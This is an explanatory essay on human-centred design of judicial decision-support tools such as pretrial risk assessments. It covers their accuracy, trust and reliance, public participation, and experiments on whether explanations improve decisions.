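# Human-centred AI design, and whether trust and legitimacy can be built into decision-support systems

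## Decision-support systems in court and the terms of the debate

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, recommendation, summary or draft but leaves the formal decision to that person. Doctors, loan officers, social workers and judges use such systems. In American criminal courts, the most studied kind is the risk assessment instrument, which turns facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of reoffending or missing court. Assistants built on language models, which summarise case files and draft text, are more recent.

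Designers who take a human-centred approach to such software start from the needs, tasks and limits of the people who will use it or be affected by it, and test it with those people. In court, the aim is for judges to trust the system for good reasons and for defendants and the public to accept it as a proper part of the proceedings. People disagree about whether design can achieve either aim, partly because they use "trust" and "legitimacy" to mean several different things.

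### One defendant at a bail hearing

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home until trial, and on what conditions. In a hypothetical case, the police have arrested a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court hearing last year. He has no convictions for felonies or violence and has never received a jail or prison sentence.

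The court in this example uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created in 2013. An assessor enters answers on nine factors covering age, the current charge and the past record. A program then adds up points separately for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA, publishes every point value in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can work out the man's result.

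| Fact about the defendant | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | – | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No missed hearing before that | 0 | – | – |
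| No past sentence of incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result on the report | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

A single fact can change the score considerably. The same man would score 4 instead of 5 for a new arrest if he were 23, or 3 if prosecutors had dropped the older charge before he was taken into custody again. The missed hearing adds the same number of points whether he overslept or was in hospital.

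Most people who score 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) are not arrested again while their case is open. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. It found that 66.0% of people with that score had no new arrest or charge during that period, and that 63.3% of people with a failure-to-appear score of 4 came to court. The same scores can correspond to different rates elsewhere. The Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, gives 55% and 73% in its *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. A court that adopts the PSA does not know its own rates until it has used the instrument for a while and analysed the results, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges.

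Local policy determines what the judge may do with the scores, so two courts given the same defendant and scores can start from different presumptions. Each court writes a release conditions matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to a presumptive level of supervision, from release with no added conditions up to regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises leaving detention out of the grid, because federal and state law determine who is eligible for it. In a matrix from the City of New Orleans, however, the highest risk level leads to a detention hearing, and a violence flag moves a defendant up one level.

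Judges are free to depart from the grid. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes it as an additional tool and leaves judges to decide by the circumstances of the case. Sometimes they plainly should depart from it. For example, a 30-year-old with no record who is accused of murder gets the lowest score on both scales and two violence points, too few for a flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research recognises this difficulty and suggests extra guidance for grave charges, but it also tells courts to limit exceptions because they might otherwise overshadow the rule. Judges therefore have full legal discretion and institutional advice to use it sparingly. Even so, *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that judges often override the tools.

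### What the instruments calculate, and how accurately

Arnold Ventures started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, it could use only about half of them, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the developers had to use data on people whom judges had chosen to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

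COMPAS, the other well-known instrument, is a commercial family of scales from Northpointe, now called equivant. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) describes one of its pretrial scales, which uses eight inputs, including pending charges, earlier missed hearings, drug history, employment and length of time in the neighbourhood. The software adds these up using weights, then converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 and a label of low, medium or high. The man's job and address, which the PSA does not use, would count here. The scale also treats a missed hearing and a new felony arrest as one outcome, so a judge who reads "high" cannot tell which is more likely. The developers estimated the weights from 2,831 felony defendants in a single Michigan county.

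A 2018 article in *Science Advances* said that COMPAS uses 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called that an error and said that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Either way, risk tools like COMPAS are simple by the standards of current AI. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one risk tool in use that relies on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

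Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tools as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk" moves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Coin-tossing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

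Severson and colleagues measured the PSA's accuracy in New Mexico and found an AUC of 0.713 for its failure-to-appear scale, 0.678 for its new-arrest scale and 0.584 for its violence flag. By the benchmarks they use, these values are good, fair and poor respectively. The COMPAS pretrial scale reached 0.694 on the data from which its developers built it, and 0.673 after they corrected for over-optimism. Its developer, equivant, told Stanford Law School in 2019 that it knew of no published study of the scale by anyone else. A different COMPAS scale, for people on probation, reached 0.71 in a study by DCJS, New York's criminal justice agency. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial instruments. If one person who had the predicted outcome is paired with one who did not, the better scales give the first person the higher risk score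 in about seven pairs out of ten.

AUC measures only how well an instrument orders people by risk. An instrument could double everyone's estimated risk and keep the same AUC, because the order of the scores would not change. Researchers have to check calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, to catch that fault, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it.

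### A language model in the same courtroom

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. An assistant built on one could turn the man's whole file, including the police report, his record and his lawyer's letters, into a one-page summary or a draft release order.

The PSA applies the same nine questions to every defendant, and the same answers always produce the same result. The assistant instead works from whatever the file contains, and it may word the summary differently and choose different facts if asked again. If the man missed his hearing because he was in hospital, the PSA has no field for the reason. A summary can include the reason, but if it doesn't, a judge who reads only the summary has no cue to ask about it.

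Errors in predictions and summaries also come to light differently. Nobody can check a prediction about the next four months on the day of the hearing. A judge can check a summary that day by reading the file, but that is the work the summary was supposed to save. Draft orders also have no overall measure of accuracy equivalent to the AUC used for predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a missed court date is a comparatively clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently difficult to measure.

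### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as an attitude: a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help with their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, its actual fitness for a given task. Reliance is behaviour, here acting on the system's output.

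Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability also affect whether they rely on a system. For example, a judge with forty hearings in one morning may follow a score that she distrusts, and a very confident judge may ignore a score that she thinks is fairly good.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for trust that matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. This is separate from the statistical calibration of a score. People misuse a system when they trust it beyond its capability, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.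 Trust should also differ between the functions of one system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The PSA illustrates why. In New Mexico, 87.3% of the people with a violence flag had no new violent offence on record while awaiting trial, compared with 95.3% of those without one, so the flag carries some information but is wrong about most of the people it marks. A judge who trusts every part of the PSA equally will trust the flag too much or the failure-to-appear scale too little.

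For reliance, the possible results fit in four cells.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a system's advice is right in 70 cases out of 100, and rejecting it means doing the opposite. A judge who always follows the advice gets 70 cases right, and one who follows it at random half the time gets 50 on average. More trust therefore helps a judge who cannot tell good advice from bad, up to a maximum of 70 correct decisions. But a judge who can partly tell them apart might follow 60 of the 70 right recommendations and reject 20 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives her 80 correct decisions. If she were persuaded to trust the system completely, she would get only 70 right, and her overreliance, measured by the number of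 wrong recommendations she follows, would rise from 10 cases to 30. Automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information, can have the same effect without any persuasion.

A questionnaire about trust cannot show which cell a decision belongs in, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who receive AI advice. Of the 22 studies they found that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 tested novices, so they are a weak basis for conclusions about judges.

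Filling in the table requires knowing whether the advice was right, which is harder in court than in an experiment. An experimenter can choose cases with known answers, but a court learns whether a defendant will come back only if the judge releases him. Even then, one missed hearing does not refute an estimate that a third of similar defendants will miss theirs.

### Two audiences for an explanation

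The judge and the defendant both have reason to ask how the system produced its score, but for different purposes. The judge has to decide how much weight to give the score. She already has the defendant's record, so she learns little from a list of the nine factors. She would gain more from knowing what the score omits and where it predicts badly. Severson and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers more information about uncertainty, particularly for violent crime.

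The defendant has to decide whether there is anything to dispute, so the list is much more useful to him than an AUC. If prosecutors dropped the older charge but the database still shows it as pending, correcting that entry lowers his score from 5 to 3.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to print the person's results on all nine factors, and the three scores, in every assessment report. The point tables are public, so a defence lawyer who has the report can recalculate the scores. The COMPAS pretrial scale gave defendants less information. In 2019 its factors were public, but equivant made the weights available only to licensed users and "stakeholders", so a defendant could find out that his unemployment counted, but not necessarily how much. By then the company had designed a replacement for California, an unweighted count of seven items, and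 cited the need for full transparency as a reason. This transparency helps a defendant check his score, but does little to help a judge recognise when the score is likely to mislead her.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Normative legitimacy is the actual entitlement, whatever people believe. Either can exist without the other. A bail judge who secretly takes money from a bail-bond company may still have the whole town's confidence. She has perceived legitimacy, but her corruption undermines her entitlement to decide. Another judge applies the law carefully and releases a man who then commits a notorious murder. The town turns against her, but her entitlement to decide hasn't changed. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but assessing normative legitimacy takes legal and philosophical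 argument.

Designers can affect how people feel about a system. Lee and See collected studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an author increased trust, though none of these is obviously linked to how well a system works. A court's software could gain trust, and perhaps perceived legitimacy, in this way without becoming more trustworthy. Trustworthiness requires better data and repeated testing on local cases. Appropriate reliance also depends on the judge and her workload, and normative legitimacy depends on the law and on who holds authority under it. The question is which of these a designer can produce.

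## What human-centred design asks of a high-stakes decision system

Designers have an established procedure for building software around the people who use it. The international standard for this procedure is ISO 9241-210 (2019), part of the series *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*. Compliance with ISO standards is voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, reviewed this standard in 2025 and left it in force.

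### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

The cycle has four activities. Designers first describe the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, and the setting where they work. They then specify what the users need, produce a design, and evaluate it with users. The design may start as a sketch and end as working software. After the evaluation, designers usually return to an earlier step, because they discover many needs only when people react to a proposed solution. They keep collecting feedback after launch.

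ISO's main measure of success is usability, which it defines as how far specified users can reach specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. A tool is therefore usable only for particular users, goals and contexts. A bail report that works for a judge with ten hearings in a morning may not work for a judge with forty.

ISO's definition of users includes the people who operate a system, use its output or support it. In a bail court, both the judge and the employee who enters the defendant's record are therefore users. Data-entry errors can have grave consequences. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) cites a murder in San Francisco by a man on bail whom an assessment had rated low risk after such an error.

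By this definition, the defendant is a stakeholder (someone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system) rather than a user. ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to cover such people, though it admits that many treat the two as synonyms in practice. ISO tells designers to identify every group that the system can affect, but its principles on involvement and evaluation mention only users. A court could therefore follow the cycle faithfully and test every version with judges without ever speaking to a defendant.

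The design of Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state's courts began using in July 2020, was flawed in the first activity, understanding the context of use. The instrument adds up points for age, gender, past convictions and similar facts to estimate the chance of a new conviction within three years. If the result is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form as a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. The state's Sentencing Commission hoped that these reports would help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

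For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and Commission staff, about the risk instrument. None of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Only two regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. One judge, unable to believe that the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, and the Commission's own figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports. A few conversations with judges at the start could have exposed this problem, which no measure of predictive accuracy would have revealed.

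### Automation and human control

A judge who uses a tool may also lose control of the decision to it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that good design can achieve high levels of both automation and human control. He treats the two as separate axes, whereas engineers long assumed that more automation meant less human control. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale reflects that assumption. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, and the person loses some control at each step up.

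One of Shneiderman's examples is the phone camera, which sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but lets the user preview the picture and touch the screen to move the focus. Another is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump with a trigger lets the patient control the doses, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between them to prevent an overdose. In the version Shneiderman prefers, the patient still asks for relief, but sensors and machine learning work out a safe dose, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records.

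He does not want both at their maximum everywhere. An airbag has to act before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to play without automated help. He also warns against too much of either. The makers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so some railways have systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, keeps excessive automation and excessive human control as the two failures to avoid.

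Shneiderman puts legal systems in a middle group of "consequential applications", where a decision-maker may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or look into the reasons for it. His design principles call for informative feedback and for rapid, reversible actions, which are harder to provide in bail decisions than with the camera or the pump. The photographer sees a bad picture at once and takes another, and the patient can feel whether the dose worked. A bail judge gets feedback weeks later, and only about the people she releases, and she can't undo the weeks a detained person has spent in jail.

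Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules meant to give people control over an algorithm often fail to do so in practice. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and compared their requirements with research on how people behave. He concludes that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a human signature makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies blame the employee who signed. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives an extreme case from finance, in which trading programs could disrupt a market before the traders in charge of them had time to react. A bail judge has more time, but perhaps only a few minutes per case.

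Shneiderman concedes part of this. He lists loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant as unsolved problems, and says researchers still need objective measures of control. Much of what he recommends is outside the interface, such as audit trails, reviews of near misses and independent oversight. Green also relies on institutions. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to use it only after public review and approval. But Shneiderman treats human control as something careful design can deliver, while Green wants the agency to prove that people have that control over each tool before anyone relies on it. Green's position is safer for courts, which lack the feedback that makes Shneiderman's best examples work.

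### Three meanings of "human-centred"

People who call a court tool human-centred may mean any of three things. The first is that the operator can use it, so the judge can find the output, understand it and act on it in the time she has. The second is that it respects the affected person, so the defendant can see the information the court holds about him, correct it and have his circumstances heard. The third is that it is answerable to the public, because accountable people chose its aims and citizens can inspect it, object to it and have it withdrawn. ISO's standard is mostly about the operator. Shneiderman adds independent oversight, which is part of answerability.

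In Pennsylvania these aims conflicted. Between 2017 and 2019 the Sentencing Commission received more than 100 public testimonies about its instrument, most of them hostile. Critics said it would reproduce racial bias. An earlier version had shown judges the defendant's score and a chart comparing him with other people. The Commission removed both and left only the two printed words. This answered the public's objection and arguably protected defendants from a stigmatising number, but it also removed most of what a judge could use. Over half of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted different information. Some asked for the calculation behind the result, and one would have preferred a plain "high, moderate, or low". Hannah Sassaman, a community organiser who had opposed the instrument, thought the changes would make it "considerably less damaging", but several judges called the result useless.

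Operators and affected people sometimes agree. About half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, as did a formerly incarcerated person who advised Pruss on the interviews. Some judges also saw that following the tool could hurt the people it was meant to help, because a pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer and a low-risk defendant facing a minor sentence might spend that time in jail.

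In this case, "answerable to the public" could mean answerable to elected representatives or to the citizens who testified. The state legislature had ordered a risk tool in 2010, and the Commission's staff said the law obliged them to produce one whatever the testimony. Most of the citizens who testified did not want the tool at all, so no change to its design could have satisfied both them and the legislature.

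### A worked example: a bail tool for 1,000 defendants

The numbers in this example are invented. A county court hears 1,000 bail cases a year and wants a tool that marks some defendants as high risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose judges detain everyone marked high risk and release everyone else, though real judges would be less consistent.

The designers begin with the context of use and learn that the judges are short of time. When they move on to requirements, the judges ask for a warning about risky defendants. The designers then have to ask what those defendants are at risk of doing, and the law on this differs between states. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Arizona and Iowa directed bail judges to consider both failure to appear and new crime, while New York had them focus on failure to appear.

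Suppose the designers build one version that predicts failure to appear and another that predicts new arrests. Each version marks 200 defendants as high risk, and 120 are on both lists. Then 80 defendants go to jail only if the court uses the first version, and a different 80 only if it uses the second. If the court detains everyone on either list, it detains 280. Pennsylvania's Commission faced a similar choice and changed its predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction after witnesses argued that arrests are a poor measure of crime and partly reflect racial profiling by the police.

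The county settles on failure to appear. Its tool scores people from 1 to 6. If the court released them all, the people at each score would behave as follows.

| Score | Defendants | Would fail to appear | Would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 | 210 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| 6 | 80 | 42 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

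These figures give an AUC of 0.69, close to that of the real instruments. The court still has to decide where "high risk" begins. A false alarm means detaining someone who would have appeared, and a miss means releasing someone who fails to appear.

| | High risk means 5 or 6 | High risk means 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 200 | 350 |
| Detained, would have failed to appear | 90 | 140 |
| False alarms | 110 | 210 |
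| Misses | 160 | 110 |

The tool and its accuracy are the same in both columns. Lowering the threshold by one point puts another 150 people in jail. This prevents 50 failures to appear but also detains 100 people who would have come to court.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is. Detaining a group prevents more harm than it causes only when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the share of the group who would fail to appear, M is the harm of one failure to appear, and F is the harm of detaining one person who would have appeared. At a score of 4, p is one third, so M has to be more than twice F. At a score of 5, M has to be more than one and a half times F. A court that considers the two errors equally bad should detain only the 80 people who score 6. The formula also understates the harm of detention, since it ignores the harm of jailing people who would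 have failed to appear.

A usability test cannot determine the right values of M and F, which depend on how much a community values liberty and how much a missed hearing harms it. By the time a designer chooses the colour of the warning or the wording of the label, somebody has already decided, perhaps without noticing, who will be detained. In Pennsylvania, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the instrument in 2019 and recommended a higher cut-off for the high-risk category to make it more accurate. The Commission agreed. It also followed their advice to leave out a separate scale for violent crime because of its false positives, but it kept gender as a factor against their recommendation. Pruss notes that the people concerned were not consulted in the technical review that led to these decisions.

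The county's last step is evaluation. A real court would see the misses, the released people who fail to appear, but not the false alarms, the detained people who would have appeared. With the higher threshold, the court releases 800 people and 160 of them (20%) fail to appear. With the lower threshold, it releases 650 and 110 of them (17%) fail to appear. The failure rate falls, but the number of people detained needlessly almost doubles. A court that judged its tool by the appearance rate alone would therefore tend to detain more people.

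Faddoul and colleagues propose an alternative, the "Handoff Tree", that makes errors harder to overlook. It shows an error rate beside every prediction and leaves the case to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. The design is still a draft, and experiments would have to test whether such information improves decisions. Someone would also have to set another threshold, for how much uncertainty is too much.

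### What participation has changed

If these choices are political, the people they affect have a claim to take part in them. Participatory design involves those people in decisions about the system, not only in testing what others have made. In Pennsylvania, public testimony changed the outcome that the instrument predicts and the information that judges see. The instrument still went ahead, and the public had no say in that decision. Probation officers, who had warned of extra work, got no extra resources.

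In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the key decisions. The researchers often wanted to go further but lacked time and money, and some used proxies, including algorithms, in place of the people affected. Delgado and colleagues suggest four questions for judging participation in a project: why it is needed, what it covers, who is involved and what form their involvement takes. For a bail tool, what participation covers matters most, because defendants who may comment on the wording of a report but not on the threshold have no influence over how many of them go to jail.

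Sources disagree about when participation happens. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes it as typically short and starting after others have set the objectives, and finds that participants rarely gain rights to audit or contest a system once it is in use. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects and found participation most often in problem framing, evaluation and governance. Mushkani's selection criteria help explain the difference. The catalogue includes only projects whose public documents showed a way for people to influence decisions, so it leaves out many of the weak cases. It provides evidence that early participation is possible, but little evidence of how often it occurs.

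*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look acceptable. ISO notes that involving users can increase their acceptance of a system, which designers usually count as a benefit. Greater acceptance may be deserved if the users' advice also improves the system, but if the advice changes nothing, the organisation has gained trust without becoming more trustworthy.

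In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) try to explain why this keeps happening. Public agencies have to document participation, so they record what fits a form, such as attendance figures and coded comments. A demand not to build the system is hard to record this way and is left out. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and examine it in 22 documents on a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit, and a surveillance ordinance in Oakland. They find that a fully documented process in Detroit changed nothing. Oakland, where the ordinance gave the public a legal role, partly avoided the trap.

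Three cases chosen for contrast cannot show how common the trap is. The theory is also hard to refute, because Pandey and Saxena read Oakland's partial success as a sign that the trap had moved elsewhere. Pennsylvania fits the theory only in part. Testimony there was formal and on the record, and it changed the instrument, although the demand to abandon the instrument failed, as the theory would predict. Pandey and Saxena's historical point is stronger. UTOPIA, an early participatory design project, produced a legal agreement backed by a trade union's authority. The workers' views counted because the union had its own power, and defendants awaiting trial seldom have comparable power.

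### Requirements that a tool could fail

A court can document every step of a design cycle and still produce a tool that helps nobody. The principles are more useful when each is paired with an observation that would show the court had failed to meet it. For a bail tool, the principles and their observations might look like this.

| Requirement | Observation that would show failure |
|---|---|
| The tool advises on a decision that judges are willing to reconsider. | Judges decide similar cases the same way before and after the launch. |
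| Judges understand the output. | In a trial session, judges cannot say which outcome the score predicts. |
| Judges can recognise bad advice. | In test cases with planted errors, judges follow faulty advice as often as sound advice. |
| Judges have time to use their discretion. | On busier days, judges override similar recommendations less often. |
| Defendants can correct their records in time. | An audit finds wrong entries that the defence saw only after the hearing. |
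| Accountable officials choose the outcome and the threshold. | No public record shows who chose them, or how many false alarms they accepted. |
| Participants can change the design, or stop it. | The final version contains nothing that they asked for, or nobody could have acted on a request to stop. |

Pennsylvania's instrument would have failed the first two tests. Judges ordered reports as often as before, and all but two of the judges Pruss interviewed had some misconception about the instrument. It would have passed only the first half of the last test.

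The test with planted errors comes closest to what Green demands, and a court has to run it on constructed cases whose right answers it knows. Comparing busy days with quiet ones also needs care, because the mix of cases may differ. Neither test requires access to the tool's code, so a court could apply both to a commercial product or an assistant built on a language model.

Someone also needs the power to act on a failure. JUSTICE, a British campaign group, has proposed that everyone who creates or uses AI in the justice system should have a duty to act responsibly. According to Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly*, this duty would oblige them to pause, redesign or even stop a system if they found significant risks to human rights or the rule of law. For the county with 1,000 defendants, that would mean setting the limits before launch and naming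 the official who must switch the tool off if the results cross them.

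## Experiments on explanation, trust and reliance

Researchers have run many versions of the test with planted errors, mostly on volunteers recruited online. Some of these experiments test whether people recognise bad advice more easily when the system adds a model explanation, an account of which inputs or steps led to its output. Designers hope that a strange explanation will make users doubt the advice. But an explanation might just make the advice more convincing, and people would then follow it more often whether it was right or wrong.

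### The standard experiment and its measures

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Four studies, including some that used both designs, showed the advice from the start. Without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind.

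In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance, which Raees and Papangelis describe. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. If a person changes their answer equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two scores add up to 100%. A total well above 100% suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad.

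In an example with invented numbers, a participant answers two equivalent sets of 100 yes-or-no questions, one with the system's advice alone and the other with advice and explanations. She and the system each answer 70 questions correctly in each set.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right final answers, plain advice | Right final answers, explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
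| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 70 |

The measures work out as follows.

| Measure | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the advice | 75 | 84 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Right final answers | 75 | 70 |

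With plain advice, the participant changed her mind in 10 of the 20 cases where she was wrong and the advice was right, and in 5 of the 20 where she was right and the advice was wrong. With explained advice, she changed her mind in 12 of 20 cases of each kind, so her decisions no longer depended on whether the advice was right. Counting only agreement would show that the explanations increased her reliance, but not that she corrected only two more of her own mistakes and gave up seven more right answers.

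Schemmer's measures leave out the ten cases in which the participant and the system made the same mistake. A plain count of overreliance would include them, although the advice changed nothing in those cases. But a good explanation might have exposed some of those shared mistakes, and neither measure would include that benefit.

A court could use these measures in training but not in daily work, because judges usually see the score in a report before recording their own view.

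### What the meta-analyses found

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in trust associated with explainability, which is about 4%. Atf and Lewis describe the correlation as moderate in their abstract but weak in their results section. "Weak" is correct on the scale they cite, which defines correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

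The studies' results also vary widely. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between them comes from something other than chance, so the average correlation of 0.2 may be a poor guide to any particular system. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis deals mainly with systems that do not generate text. A correlation also does not establish the direction of influence, since people who already like a system may find its explanations clearer.

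People sometimes trust a system for reasons other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that gave residents a tool for tracking their carbon footprint. Users appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect on their experience or on whether they meant to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company looking for profit.

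*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 papers. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops model explanations. Haag made two comparisons of performance, measured as the share of decisions that participants got right.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | about 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
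| Explained advice against plain advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' results spread around the average. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, explained advice would raise accuracy by about 3 points over no advice, but by only about half a point over plain advice. The 0.52 is therefore mostly the benefit of having advice, and citing it as the benefit of explanation uses the wrong comparison.

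Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the last could easily be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Haag's earlier *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024) had found the same average from 14 papers, so nearly doubling the number of papers made the estimate more precise but no larger.

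The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Haag compared explanations that list the most influential inputs, explanations that show similar past cases, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what change in the inputs would have changed the output. All the studies used classification tasks, in which participants choose between fixed options and each choice is right or wrong. Sorting defendants by whether they will come to court is a similar task, but we can learn little from Haag's averages about a different kind of task, such as writing a release order with the help of a language model.

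### Why trust can rise while accuracy stays the same

The two meta-analyses are compatible because Atf and Lewis studied trust, while Haag studied how well people performed. Suppose explanations make the participant in the example slightly more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. Compared with when she gets advice alone, she switches to the system's answer in two more of the 20 cases where only the system is right, and in two more of the 20 where only she is right. She now agrees with the system in 79 cases instead of 75, and may well say that she trusts it more, but she still gets 75 answers right because she has gained two and lost two.

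Attitude and behaviour are also only loosely connected. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about their reliance on a system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. An explanation could therefore improve people's questionnaire answers considerably but change their decisions only a little.

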